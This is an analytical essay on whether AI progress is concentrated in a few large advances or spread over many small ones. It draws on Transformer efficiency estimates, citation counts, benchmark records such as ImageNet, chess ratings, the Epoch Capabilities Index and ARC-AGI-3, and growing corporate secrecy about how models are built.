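The largest Transformer in the experiments had only 29 million parameters, and the 2023 training run used roughly 100,000 times as much computation as the largest experiments. Extrapolating that far turns slight errors in the exponents into large errors in the estimated total gain. When Gundlach and colleagues widened or narrowed the gap between the LSTM and Transformer exponents by 25%, while keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ operations fixed, the total ranged from 485x to 35,860x.

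The concentration of the gain in a few innovations varies much less than the total gain. If the whole change in the total falls on the Transformer's share, the effective number of innovations is about 2.2 at the low end of the total's range and 1.6 at the high end. The 3,360x figure is little more than an order-of-magnitude estimate, but most plausible errors in it would not change the conclusion that one or two innovations dominate.

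An unfairly weak LSTM baseline would be a more serious problem. Researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers, and few tried to scale LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues tuned the learning rates of both designs and found that LSTMs with two layers did worse than those with one. They say that better settings might still narrow the gap or change the exponents. But their models read passages of only 128 tokens, and Transformers may do relatively better on long passages, so the tests could also have understated the Transformers' advantage.

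Researchers disagree about whether designs differ in their exponents. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2021 study that found a steeper curve for Transformers than for LSTMs in speech recognition, but also two studies that found little difference between designs. Cunningham and colleagues nevertheless treat it as settled that past progress favoured large training runs, which seems too strong for a result that depends so much on one pair of exponents measured in small models. Forethought is more cautious and regards scale dependence as only weak evidence against using past algorithmic progress to predict future progress.

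Gundlach and colleagues excluded better data from the 3,360x because they considered the estimates too uncertain. Most older collections of web text were within about 3x of one another in efficiency, but one newer collection has a claimed gain of 10x. The reconstruction also stops in 2023, before reasoning models, whose benefit other researchers have put at about 10x in training computation. Including both 10x gains would raise the effective number to about 3.4.

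Ho and colleagues' estimate of 22,000x is 6.5 times the reconstruction's 3,360x. The gap could come from data, errors in the exponents or many small innovations. If small innovations explained the whole gap, the effective number would be about 2.7. But the two totals cover different periods, since the 22,000x starts in 2014 and the reconstruction in 2012. Eleven years of halving every eight months would produce about 93,000x, which would widen the gap to 28x. Even if countless tiny improvements explained that larger gap, the effective number would be only 3.6.

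The 22,000x estimate may itself be too high. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, pointed out that companies choose how much data and computation to use after seeing how good their methods are. A company with better methods might use less data because it can still match its rivals. Data would then look less useful than it is, because some models trained on little of it would perform well. An equation like Ho and colleagues' would therefore attribute too much of the improvement to the passage of time, which they interpret as better methods.

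Whitfill found a sign of this bias. The exponent for the effect of data is about 0.37 in controlled experiments but about 0.04 in Ho and colleagues' fit. Since the estimated rate of progress is inversely proportional to this exponent, he suggested as a first pass that the estimated rate was about nine times too high. Because gains compound, a rate nine times lower would reduce the total gain to about 3x, far less than the roughly 2,400x left by dividing the total by nine.

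That is hard to reconcile with experiments in which switching to a modern Transformer alone gains 5.9x or 7.9x in tiny models. Whitfill himself noted that the two exponents could differ for many other reasons, and Ho and colleagues attribute the difference to the scale of the models in their data. The estimate could also be too low if the companies with the most data have the best methods. In Whitfill's simulations with a true rate of 45% a year, the estimated rate was 93% when better methods were paired with less data and 16.5% when they were paired with more. His argument is a good reason to distrust the total, but it doesn't apply to the Transformer's measured advantage, because the experimenters chose how much computation each design used.

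Evidence from newer models is still inconclusive. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates progress by finding later models that match an earlier one with less computation, but its estimates vary very widely. The data also include too few earlier models of different sizes to test whether progress depends on scale.

### One advance or a bundle

The effective number is two when the Transformer is counted as a single advance, but its designers combined several existing ideas. The main one was *attention*, which lets a network weigh how relevant each word is to the others. In 2014, researchers had added attention to recurrent translation networks, which read text in sequence, as LSTMs do. The Transformer also used shortcut connections between layers, which had become popular in image recognition in 2015, and layer normalisation, from 2016. Its designers' new step in 2017 was to remove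 the recurrence and rely on attention.

The LSTMs that Gundlach and colleagues tested had no attention, so the 352x gain combines the effect of attention with that of the transformer's other changes. Counting it as two equal advances would raise the effective number of advances from 1.8 to 3.4, and counting it as four equal advances would raise it to about 6.

Experiments partly show which features mattered. When Gundlach and colleagues returned a Transformer to the older type and position of normalisation, method of marking word order, activation function and learning-rate schedule, its exponent fell from 0.093 to 0.089, only about 15% of the way to the LSTM's 0.067. The Transformer's advantage therefore grows with scale mostly because of features that both versions shared, such as attention, the shortcuts and the absence of recurrence.

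Older comparisons suggest that adding attention to earlier designs was not enough to match the Transformer's efficiency. Sanderson and colleagues estimated from published translation results that the Transformer gained 20x to 50x over the best earlier systems. The upper figure comes from a comparison with ConvS2S, which already used attention, but it somewhat overstates the gain because the ConvS2S result combined several separately trained networks. Ho and colleagues cite another measurement, in which a Transformer matched a 2014 translation network that had no attention with 61 times less computation. The two studies used different targets, so dividing one figure by the other would not isolate attention's contribution. But if attention had been responsible for nearly all of the gain, the Transformer's advantage over systems that already had it should have been much smaller.

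A better test would add attention to LSTMs and train them at many sizes. If their loss then fell as steeply with size as a Transformer's, attention, introduced in 2014, would account for most of the gain. If it fell more slowly, removing recurrence would account for more of the gain. The components might also help little until all of them are in place, in which case dividing the credit between them would be arbitrary.

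Removing the recurrence also lets a chip do a Transformer's operations for a whole passage at once, whereas an LSTM must finish each step before starting the next. Compute-equivalent gain doesn't measure this benefit because it counts only arithmetic operations. Ho and colleagues suggested that this kind of convenience may have made some of the later growth in computation possible. If so, the Transformer was a larger advance than its measured gain indicates.

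### Measured gains and citations

Five well-known papers allow a rough check of Hanson's assumption that larger advances attract more citations. The Adam and Transformer papers each have well over 100,000 citations on Google Scholar, so the table gives only orders of magnitude.

| Paper | Year | Measured gain | Citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 2014 | 1.67x (AdamW over SGD) | Over 100,000 |
| Layer normalisation | 2016 | 1.4x–1.8x | Over 10,000 |
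| Transformer | 2017 | 352x at 2023 scale | Over 100,000 |
| Rotary embeddings | 2021 | 1.35x–1.9x | Thousands |
| Chinchilla | 2022 | 3.7x at 2023 scale | Thousands |

The Transformer ranks at or near the top in both efficiency gain and citations, but the other innovations rank differently on the two measures. On a log scale, the Transformer's gain is about eleven times Adam's, and Chinchilla's is two and a half times Adam's. Yet the Transformer and Adam papers have citation counts of the same order of magnitude, and Chinchilla has far fewer citations than Adam.

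Much of this difference has little to do with the size of the advances. Adam has had eight more years to collect citations, and people use it to train almost every kind of neural network, while Chinchilla's advice matters mainly to those who train large language models. The table's figure for Adam's gain may also be too low. Gundlach and colleagues found that SGD with careful settings could come fairly close to Adam, but that training was noticeably less stable. A reliable method saves researchers many failed runs, which a comparison of successful runs does not count.

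Other innovations have almost no compute-equivalent gain but are plainly useful. FlashAttention does nearly the same arithmetic as the method it replaced, yet it cut the training time of Sanderson and colleagues' larger model from 484 minutes to 320. Multi-query attention, which reduces how much a model must keep in memory, left training speed about the same but made text generation about 12 times faster in its original test. Citations to these papers may reflect real advances that compute-equivalent gain does not capture.

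Citations could still indicate how concentrated progress is, even if they rank individual papers badly. The effective number for the five measured gains is about two, since the Transformer dominates and Chinchilla adds most of the rest. It is also about two for the citations, because Adam and the Transformer have nearly all of them. Hanson's test requires only that gains and citations be similarly concentrated. But all five papers are famous, so they cannot show whether the thousands of rarely cited papers contributed as little as their citations suggest. To find out, researchers would have to measure the gains from a random sample of published methods, including those that hardly anybody adopted.

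## Whether benchmark records move in jumps

Even a large innovation like the Transformer need not cause a sudden jump in what AI systems can do, because much of its advantage appeared only as developers used more computation. Benchmark records are a more direct test for such jumps, including any that come from thresholds.

### AlexNet and chess programs

Many people date the rise of deep learning to AlexNet's victory in the 2012 ImageNet competition. Entrants wrote programs to label photographs, and a program made an error if the correct label was not among its five best guesses. The lowest error rate was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. AlexNet cut it to 16.4%.

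AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts this jump at three, four or six years, depending on the scale. The table reproduces the calculation and adds the error rate AlexNet would have needed for a ten-year jump.

| Scale | Progress, 2010–2011 | Progress, 2011–2012 | Size of jump | Error rate needed for a ten-year jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 2.4 points | 9.4 points | 3 years | Below zero |
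| Halvings of the error rate | 0.13 | 0.65 | 4 years | 9.7% |
| Images labelled per error | 0.33 | 2.22 | 6 years | 13.3% |

On the plain error rate, AlexNet would have needed a negative error rate to count as a ten-year jump. On the other two scales, it would have had to match results that the field reached one or two years later. The earlier rate of progress is also doubtful, since two competitions are too few to show whether progress followed a straight line or a curve. Advances in a young, fast-moving field can hardly ever pass a ten-year test, so AlexNet's failure to do so is weak evidence that it was a small advance.

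AlexNet's win in 2012 looks more like the first of four years of much faster progress than a single leap. The winning error rate in the ImageNet competition fell by 9% between 2010 and 2011, and by 36% in 2012. It fell by another 29%, 43% and 47% in the next three years as other teams built deeper networks, judging by the results in Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues' *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2015) and the 2015 winner's error rate of 3.6%. By then the best program made fewer errors than the better human annotator in AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet*, whose error rate was 5.1%.

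A commenter asked Hanson whether image recognition and machine translation were evidence that progress is lumpy. The error rate on ImageNet had dropped by more than ten points in four years, mostly because researchers scaled up one type of neural network, and the commenter believed that most researchers had not expected this. Hanson replied that the departure from trend looks much smaller relative to the hardware and other resources that went into these tasks. He added that some part of any large field is always moving faster than the rest, so the question is whether the fast part is unusually big.

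History supports Hanson's first point. In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, Koch and Peterson (2024) argue that deep learning took over because it benefited more than other methods from large datasets and better computing technology, not because of any major intellectual advance. But even if the insight was small, what computers could recognise in 2012 would still have surprised anyone interested in the question. Hanson's second point has held up less well, because the fast-moving part turned out to include speech, translation, games and eventually most of machine learning.

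Translation also shows how a record can exaggerate a jump. In 2016 Google replaced its older translation system with a neural network that made an average of 60% fewer errors in a human evaluation of simple sentences (Wu, Schuster and colleagues, *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, 2016). Users received that improvement all at once, but researchers had been improving neural translation for at least two years.

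Chess has a much longer record. The Swedish Chess Computer Association plays chess programs against one another on standard hardware and rates them by their results. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found no jump of ten years or more in the best rating between 1984 and 2018. The most notable jump, of four years, came in 2008, when the association moved some programs to a computer with a faster processor and eight times as much memory. The average program gained 120 rating points, enough to score about two thirds of the points in games against an opponent with its old rating.

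A new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead at the same time. Other rating lists also recorded a large jump that year without changing their hardware, so the new software contributed too. Chess was a much fairer test than ImageNet because it had more than two decades of earlier results, and its progress was smooth. However, the list covers ordinary programs, so it would have missed a jump by a special-purpose machine such as IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997.

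### Sixteen steps from GPT-4 to GPT-5.5 Pro

A measure that covers many tasks depends less on the quirks of any one. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from over 50 benchmarks. Epoch assumes that a model's score on each benchmark rises along an S-shaped curve as the model becomes more capable, then estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty by finding the values that best fit all the scores together. It fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

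The table lists every record from GPT-4 to GPT-5.5 Pro in the data that Epoch AI used in September 2026. Models released on the same day share a row, which gives the higher score.

| Model | Release | Index | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.5 | 0.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 127.6 | 1.1 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.8 | 1.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 | 1.2 |
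| o1-preview and o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 6.6 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 144.6 | 2.0 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 2.4 |
| o3-pro | June 2025 | 147.5 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 2.5 |
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | 150.3 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | 156.2 | 1.2 |
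| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.6 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 3.2 |

The index rose by 35.5 points in 16 steps. The two largest steps came from OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini in September 2024 and o1 in December, and together they make up just over a third of the gain. The squares of the 16 gains add up to about 129, so the effective number of steps is

35.5² / 129 ≈ 9.8

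Counting same-day releases separately gives 21 steps and raises the effective number to about 11. But OpenAI published o1's test results in September 2024, alongside o1-preview, so the two largest steps could equally count as one advance. The effective number would then be 6.

AI Impacts' formula gives the size of the o1-preview jump in years. Between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the record rose by 3.8 points in 1.27 years, or 3.0 points a year. OpenAI released o1-preview 0.23 years after Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and it scored 5.8 points more:

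5.8 / 3.0 − 0.23 ≈ 1.7 years

Using o1-mini's slightly higher score gives 2.0 years. Even counting everything from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to o1 as one jump gives 3.7 years, far below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. A jump could pass the ten-year test on this index, unlike on ImageNet's plain error rate, because the index has no ceiling. However, these figures extrapolate from only 15 months of earlier progress.

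### Estimation error and release dates

GPT-4's score is the weakest part of this calculation. Epoch AI gives it a 90% interval from 120.8 to 130.1. If the true score was 121, the earlier rate was about 7 points a year, and the o1-preview jump equaled only seven months of progress at that rate. If it was 129, the earlier rate was 0.8 points a year, and the jump equaled about seven years of progress.

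The jump looks smaller when data from before GPT-4 are included. When Epoch AI extended the index back to December 2021, it estimated a rate of about 8 points a year before April 2024. At that rate, o1-preview was about six months ahead of the trend. But Epoch AI warns that scores from before 2023 are highly uncertain, and a model can receive a score with as few as four benchmark results.

Many of the smaller steps may not be real improvements. GPT-5 Pro beat GPT-5 by 0.3 points, but the 90% interval for GPT-5 Pro's score runs from 148.9 to 152.5. The latest record is also uncertain. In Epoch AI's July 2026 data, Claude Fable 5 was 0.3 points behind GPT-5.5 Pro, but by September it was 0.8 points ahead. If only clear improvements counted as records, some steps would merge into larger ones and the effective number would fall.

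Release dates affect the effective number even more. GPT-4 led the index for 352 days, while the median lead since then has been about seven weeks. If progress had been perfectly steady and the release dates had been the same, Claude 3 Opus would have arrived with almost a third of the total gain, because it came after such a long wait. The effective number would have been 7.4, lower than the actual 9.8, even though progress in this example has no jumps.

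An observer who followed only GPT-4, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 Pro would see two steps, of 23.8 and 11.7 points, with an effective number of 1.8. GPT-5 gained almost ten times as much over GPT-4 as over o3-pro, the previous record holder, so the size of its advance depends on which earlier model people were using.

Measuring jumps in years largely avoids this problem, since steady progress gives a jump of zero however long companies wait between releases. But the result still depends on whether a model is dated by when its results were first shown or by when it was released. OpenAI showed o3's results in December 2024, three days after releasing o1, and released the model in April 2025. If the released version was as capable as the one demonstrated, the record rose by about 17 points in the second half of 2024. That would be a jump of about five years at the rate before o1-preview.

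### Steady progress and sudden scores

Scores on a single benchmark can rise much more abruptly than the index. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an AI can work out the rules of unfamiliar, game-like environments without instructions. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best AI score was about 0.5%, by Claude Opus 4.6 (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). The foundation later reported that Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, 2026).

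Yet Claude Opus 5 followed the trend on the Epoch Capabilities Index. It scored 6.6 points more than Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released 24 weeks earlier. That is about 14 points a year, the same as Epoch AI's estimate of the trend since September 2024.

Steady growth in ability can cause a sudden rise in a score if most of the problems are about equally hard. Let *a* be a system's ability and *d* the difficulty of the benchmark. A common assumption is that the score follows a *logistic curve*:

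score = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − d))

Suppose that ability rises by exactly one unit a month and equals the difficulty in month 6.

| Month | Score | Gain over two months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | |
| 2 | 1.8% | 1.6 points |
| 4 | 12% | 10 points |
| 6 | 50% | 38 points |
| 8 | 88% | 38 points |
| 10 | 98.2% | 10 points |
| 12 | 99.8% | 1.6 points |

A straight line through the scores from the first four months would rise by about 3 points a month. Against that line, the score of 50% in month 6 would look like 11 months of progress arriving at once, although ability grew no faster than before. A real jump in ability can also go unnoticed. If a system gained three months' worth of ability overnight, its score would rise from 12% to 73% in month 4, but only from 98.2% to 99.9% in month 10.

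Inverting the curve gives ability relative to difficulty, or the logarithm of the odds of success:

a − d = ln(score / (1 − score))

For ARC-AGI-3, this rises from −5.3 in March to −0.8 in July and 0.5 in September, a rate of about 1.1 units a month at first and 1.0 after July. The three results fit steady progress well, but three points fit many curves, and this curve assumes the relationship it is meant to test. The March score is also so close to zero that a few lucky successes would change it a lot.

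GPT-6 Astra's result also depends on its *harness*, the software that passes information to the model, manages its memory and carries out its actions. The 62.7% comes from the standard harness that the foundation uses to compare different companies' models. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that used memory features designed by OpenAI. That gap is larger than the one between Claude Opus 5 and Astra on the standard harness. Someone who compared results from different harnesses could easily mistake a better harness for a leap by the model.

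Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI, rose similarly. The best score was about 5% at launch in July 2025 and 97.6% in September 2026, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* by the technology outlet QbitAI (2026). But these scores come from different versions of the test. The first had 50 problems, while Epoch AI's corrected version of June 2026 has 43, after a review that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. A correct answer is marked wrong if the answer key is wrong, so fixing the key can raise scores even if the AI hasn't improved.

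Corrections cannot explain most of the rise from two or three solved problems to 42 out of 43. However, the rise took 14 months, and a record that begins near zero and ends near 100% includes only the steep part of the curve. Developers also create new benchmarks because current systems rarely fail the old ones. They tend to choose problems slightly too hard for those systems, which makes a fast rise soon afterwards more likely.

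### Emergent abilities and partial credit

Some researchers have argued that abilities appear suddenly as language models grow. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. In one of their examples, versions of GPT-3 almost always failed at problems such as adding three-digit numbers until training used about 2 × 10²² operations, after which accuracy rose sharply.

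Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the choice of metric creates most of these jumps. Suppose a five-digit answer is marked correct only when every digit is right. Raising the chance of getting each digit right from 50% to 70% to 90% then raises the score from 3% to 17% to 59%, while the average number of wrong digits falls evenly from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5.

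They tested this explanation on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they measured how far each answer was from the correct one, performance improved smoothly with model size. Larger test samples also showed that the smaller models' accuracy was above zero but too low for the original tests to detect. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two metrics. One gives credit only for an exact match, and the other only if the model rates the correct option highest. They also made abilities seem to emerge in image recognition networks by choosing a similarly strict metric.

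This is strong evidence that many of the jumps come from how answers are scored, but the jumps can still matter. A bank cannot use a sum with one wrong digit, so the strict metric is right for some purposes. A smoother metric helps mainly with prediction, because someone who counts wrong digits may be able to tell that a system will become useful even when its score for complete answers is still close to zero.

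Later work suggests that scoring is only part of the explanation. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared models of different sizes at many points during training. On some tasks, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a certain value, even under metrics that gave partial credit. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities*, trained the same small models repeatedly from different random starting points. Some runs succeeded at a task and others failed, with few in between. The share that succeeded rose gradually with model size, so a single series of models could show a jump even though the average rose smoothly.

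Sudden improvement can still be predictable. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) studied about 100 public models in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. They found that several supposedly emergent abilities followed S-shaped curves, which they could forecast from weaker models.

All of these results concern the size of models or the amount of training, and a threshold in either need not produce a jump over time. Suppose an ability goes from useless to reliable as training computation grows tenfold. At the 4.1-fold annual growth typical of notable models up to 2023, that increase takes about 20 months. The record would jump only if one company skipped the intermediate sizes, or if nobody published results for them.

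### Thousands of benchmarks

In *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) collected data on 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language processing. Records commonly rose steadily, levelled off after early gains, or stayed flat for a while before a sudden burst of progress. Scores on many benchmarks quickly approached the maximum, and gains on different tasks were prone to unforeseen bursts.

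These bursts count against the view that progress is smooth on every task. But a flat stretch may only mean that nobody was trying to beat the record. If a team applies a new general method to a benchmark that others have neglected for three years, the record will reflect three years of the field's progress in a single jump. Many of the benchmarks in the study never came into wide use, so this could have happened often. This explanation would also fit Christiano's prediction that progress is smoothest on measures people work hard to improve.

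Smooth records on popular benchmarks may reflect which ideas researchers try as well as how large the available advances are. Koch and Peterson argue that benchmarking made AI research more conservative, because it rewards accuracy on a fixed task and discourages researchers from exploring much besides larger versions of existing models. A researcher who needs to beat the record by next month will probably prefer a small, dependable gain to a new approach that may score worse at first.

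Ott and his co-authors used the benchmarks' ordinary scores and did not calculate how many years of earlier progress each burst equalled. Some bursts would probably shrink or disappear if researchers converted the scores to log odds. A fairer estimate would use only benchmarks with many entries each year and compare the size of the jumps before and after that conversion.

### A jump or a faster trend

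A jump moves performance to a higher level, while a change of pace makes it rise faster from then on. In AI, changes of pace have recently contributed more than jumps. Epoch AI fitted one straight line to the records set by ordinary language models, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, and another to those set by reasoning models. The line for ordinary models rises by about 6 points a year, and the line for reasoning models rises by 14.

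When o1-preview appeared in September 2024, the line for reasoning models was at 137.3 and the line for ordinary models was at 132.6. The initial jump was 4.7 points, or about nine months of progress at the slower rate. By April 2026, the reasoning line had reached 160.1. The ordinary line would have reached 142.9 if it had continued, which is 17.2 points lower. The initial jump accounts for 27% of that gap and the faster pace for 73%.

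The split is approximate because nobody knows how ordinary models would have improved after February 2025, when GPT-4.5, the last one in Epoch AI's analysis, was released. The date when the pace changed is also uncertain. An earlier Epoch AI analysis dated a 90% acceleration in the index to April 2024, five months before o1-preview. It dated a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete, to October 2024. Reasoning models could not have caused an acceleration that began before their release, but with so few records on either side, the estimated date could easily be wrong by several months. Epoch AI describes the match in timing as rough.

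The airspeed record, like the superconductor record in 1987, jumped and then rose faster than before. In 1956 the Fairey Delta 2, a British research aircraft, beat the record by the equivalent of 19 years of progress. According to AI Impacts, the record had been rising by 16 miles per hour a year and rose by 129 a year afterwards. The changes in AI in 2024 were modest by comparison, with a jump of perhaps one or two years of progress and a rate that roughly doubled.

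A lasting change of pace makes the count of ten effective steps harder to interpret. If reasoning models are a single advance that developers kept exploiting, many of the later records are part of that one step. Crediting that advance with the whole 17.2-point gap would lower the effective number to about four, even if the rest of the gain came from countless tiny improvements. Four is probably too low, because developers also used more computation and improved their methods in other ways after 2024. The index measures only what each model can do, so it cannot separate these causes.

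The distinction also matters for anyone who watches benchmarks for warning signs. A search for ten-year jumps would have found none in 2024, but over the next 19 months the index rose as much as it would have in more than four years at the earlier pace.

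## What unpublished work could change

Citation counts and benchmark records leave out work that companies don't publish. Several readers raised this problem in 2018, when Hanson proposed his citation test. One claimed that almost none of the progress in computer science happens at universities, and that nobody would expect to read about recent work on smaller nuclear warheads in a journal. A company that has made a major advance doesn't want to tip off its competitors, and it may not want to reveal how much data it collects. Another reader suspected that citations follow the same curve in every field because academics write nearly all the papers. The most advanced marketing research could be a trade secret at Amazon or Google, and trading firms are notoriously secretive about their algorithms.

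Hanson replied that people who called recent progress rapid or lumpy were pointing to published results, so there had to be enough published results to test the claim. In the post that proposed the test, *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness*, he had complained that machine learning researchers often call their own projects huge and expect them to do everything soon. Citations offered a way to check such claims without relying on the researchers' enthusiasm.

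### What companies no longer disclose

His reply was good in 2018, because DeepMind had described AlphaGo Zero in a journal and Google had published the Transformer, so other researchers could cite both. But it doesn't show that published advances are typical of all advances. A trading firm can profit from a secret algorithm for years, though a company that sells AI can't easily hide a big advance for long, because customers see what its products can do.

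Since then, leading companies have kept publishing their models' scores but have disclosed much less about how they built the models. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes GPT-4 as a Transformer that was trained to predict text and then trained further using human feedback. It gives no further details about the model's size, architecture, hardware, training data, training method or training compute. OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons. Nobody can tell from the scores whether GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 because of one insight, many small ones or more computation. Citations don't help either, because researchers cite the report whenever they use or test the model.

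Google DeepMind has become more secretive too. Seven current and former research scientists said in 2025 that the company had made it harder to publish, according to a news report excerpted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). "Strategic" papers on generative AI had to wait six months, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. One scientist could not imagine the company releasing the Transformer paper now. DeepMind blocked some papers altogether, according to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*. Some of the withheld studies showed weaknesses in Google's own models or in OpenAI's rather than an advance, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. These accounts are mostly anonymous and don't give the number of papers affected.

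In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document that explains how a company built and tested a model. Google published a six-page card three weeks later, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025). Meta published no technical report for its flagship model Llama 4, as Stanford University's HAI institute noted in *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*. By 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had stopped disclosing the training code, parameter counts, dataset sizes and training times of several of their largest models, according to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026).

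*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) rates developers' openness out of 100. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though some of that fall may come from new questions and newly rated companies. Training data and training computation were among the topics companies disclosed least about.

Published papers have become more open. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, used language models to examine 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences. Among papers that reported experiments, the share with both open code and open data rose from 11% in 2014 to 64% in 2024. The share with an industry author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and has since fallen. Coakley and colleagues suggest that the remaining industry papers may be essentially academic research, and that companies may have become more reluctant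 to publish the work closest to their products. If so, published papers now represent the field's work less well, even though they have become easier to check.

Hanson's reply therefore still holds for AlphaGo Zero and the Transformer, but not for reasoning models. The two largest steps on the Epoch Capabilities Index between GPT-4 and GPT-5.5 Pro came from OpenAI's first reasoning models, and OpenAI published their scores but not the method.

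### Bundling, smoothing and omission

Secrecy can make progress look lumpier than it is when a company releases many hidden improvements together, or *bundles* them. If a company improves its model by 2 points a month on a benchmark but releases nothing for ten months, the public then sees a single jump of 20 points. The effective number of advances is 10 inside the company and 1 in the public record.

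If a company improves a system in secret by 2 points a month for ten months and then releases it, its steady progress can look like a sudden jump. AI Impacts' formula for discontinuities corrects for this if the public record had also been rising by 2 points a month, because it subtracts the ten months of waiting. The correction is incomplete if the secret project was faster than everyone else's. If rivals had started from the same point and published improvements of 1 point a month, the release would be ten months ahead of the trend, a real lead that the company had built up gradually.

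Some of GPT-4's results were close to what OpenAI's engineers expected, although the model looked like a leap to users. It scored 298 out of 400 on a simulated bar exam, compared with 213 for GPT-3.5. Shortly after training began, OpenAI accurately forecast GPT-4's final loss using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. Before training ended, it also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve most groups of problems in a programming test, and nearly all of those forecasts were accurate. But OpenAI reported no such forecast for the bar exam and acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict.

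*Smoothing* makes progress look more gradual than it is. Suppose a company makes a 20-point advance in one day and releases it through ten monthly models that each gain 2 points. The effective number is 1 inside the company and 10 in the public record. If the record had previously risen by 1 point a month, an immediate release would have been 19 months ahead of the trend. With staged releases, the public sees only ten months of progress at twice the previous speed. The faster pace of the Capabilities Index since 2024 could in principle include a smoothed jump.

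A company might release an advance slowly because the full version is expensive to run, because it needs more safety tests, or because a longer lead earns more money. But competition limits the delay. If a rival matched the whole 20-point advance after four months, when the company had released only 8 points of it, the company would have to release the rest or fall behind.

Secrecy can also make citations look too even by keeping major papers out of the count. Suppose a field produces nine ordinary papers that receive 10 citations each and one major paper that would receive 110. With all ten papers, the Gini coefficient is 0.45 and the effective number is about 3. If a company keeps the major paper secret, the coefficient falls to 0 and the effective number rises to 9. If five other teams then rediscover and publish the result, and their papers split the 110 citations equally, the coefficient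 rises only to 0.19 and the effective number rises to 12.

Real citation counts can be almost as sensitive to one missing paper. In Franceschet's sample of 9,013 conference papers, removing the most cited one nearly triples the effective number. Withholding papers at random would usually have much less effect, but DeepMind's reported policy is strictest with innovations that competitors could exploit, which probably include some of the most important ones.

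It is difficult to measure how much work goes unpublished. According to *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025), the share of papers at leading AI conferences that had industry funding fell from 11% in 2020 to 9% in 2022. Papers funded by large technology companies attract more citations than others, so losing them would tend to spread citations more evenly across the remaining papers. But the fall was small, and it may reflect cost-cutting or a preference for preprints. It also came before the restrictions that DeepMind's scientists described.

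If omission has grown since 2017, citation inequality in computer science has probably risen more than Lu and colleagues found. Growing omission could also explain some of the slight fall in inequality after its peak.

### Hidden from the public or from rivals

Hanson originally wanted to know whether one team could get far ahead of the rest, and that depends on what its rivals know. If five companies discover the same technique in the same month and none of them publishes it, the literature is missing a major advance, but nobody has gained a lead. The literature would look the same if only one of them had discovered it, but that company would be ahead.

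Rivals can also see what a model does without learning how it works. OpenAI let people use o1 but hid the raw reasoning that the model produced before answering. Its reasons included "competitive advantage", user experience and the option of monitoring the reasoning, according to a company statement quoted in *o1* (2024) on the website LifeArchitect. The software developer Simon Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, took this to mean that OpenAI did not want other companies to train their models on reasoning it had paid to develop. Even so, every rival learned from the release that the approach worked, which is valuable to know when deciding what to research.

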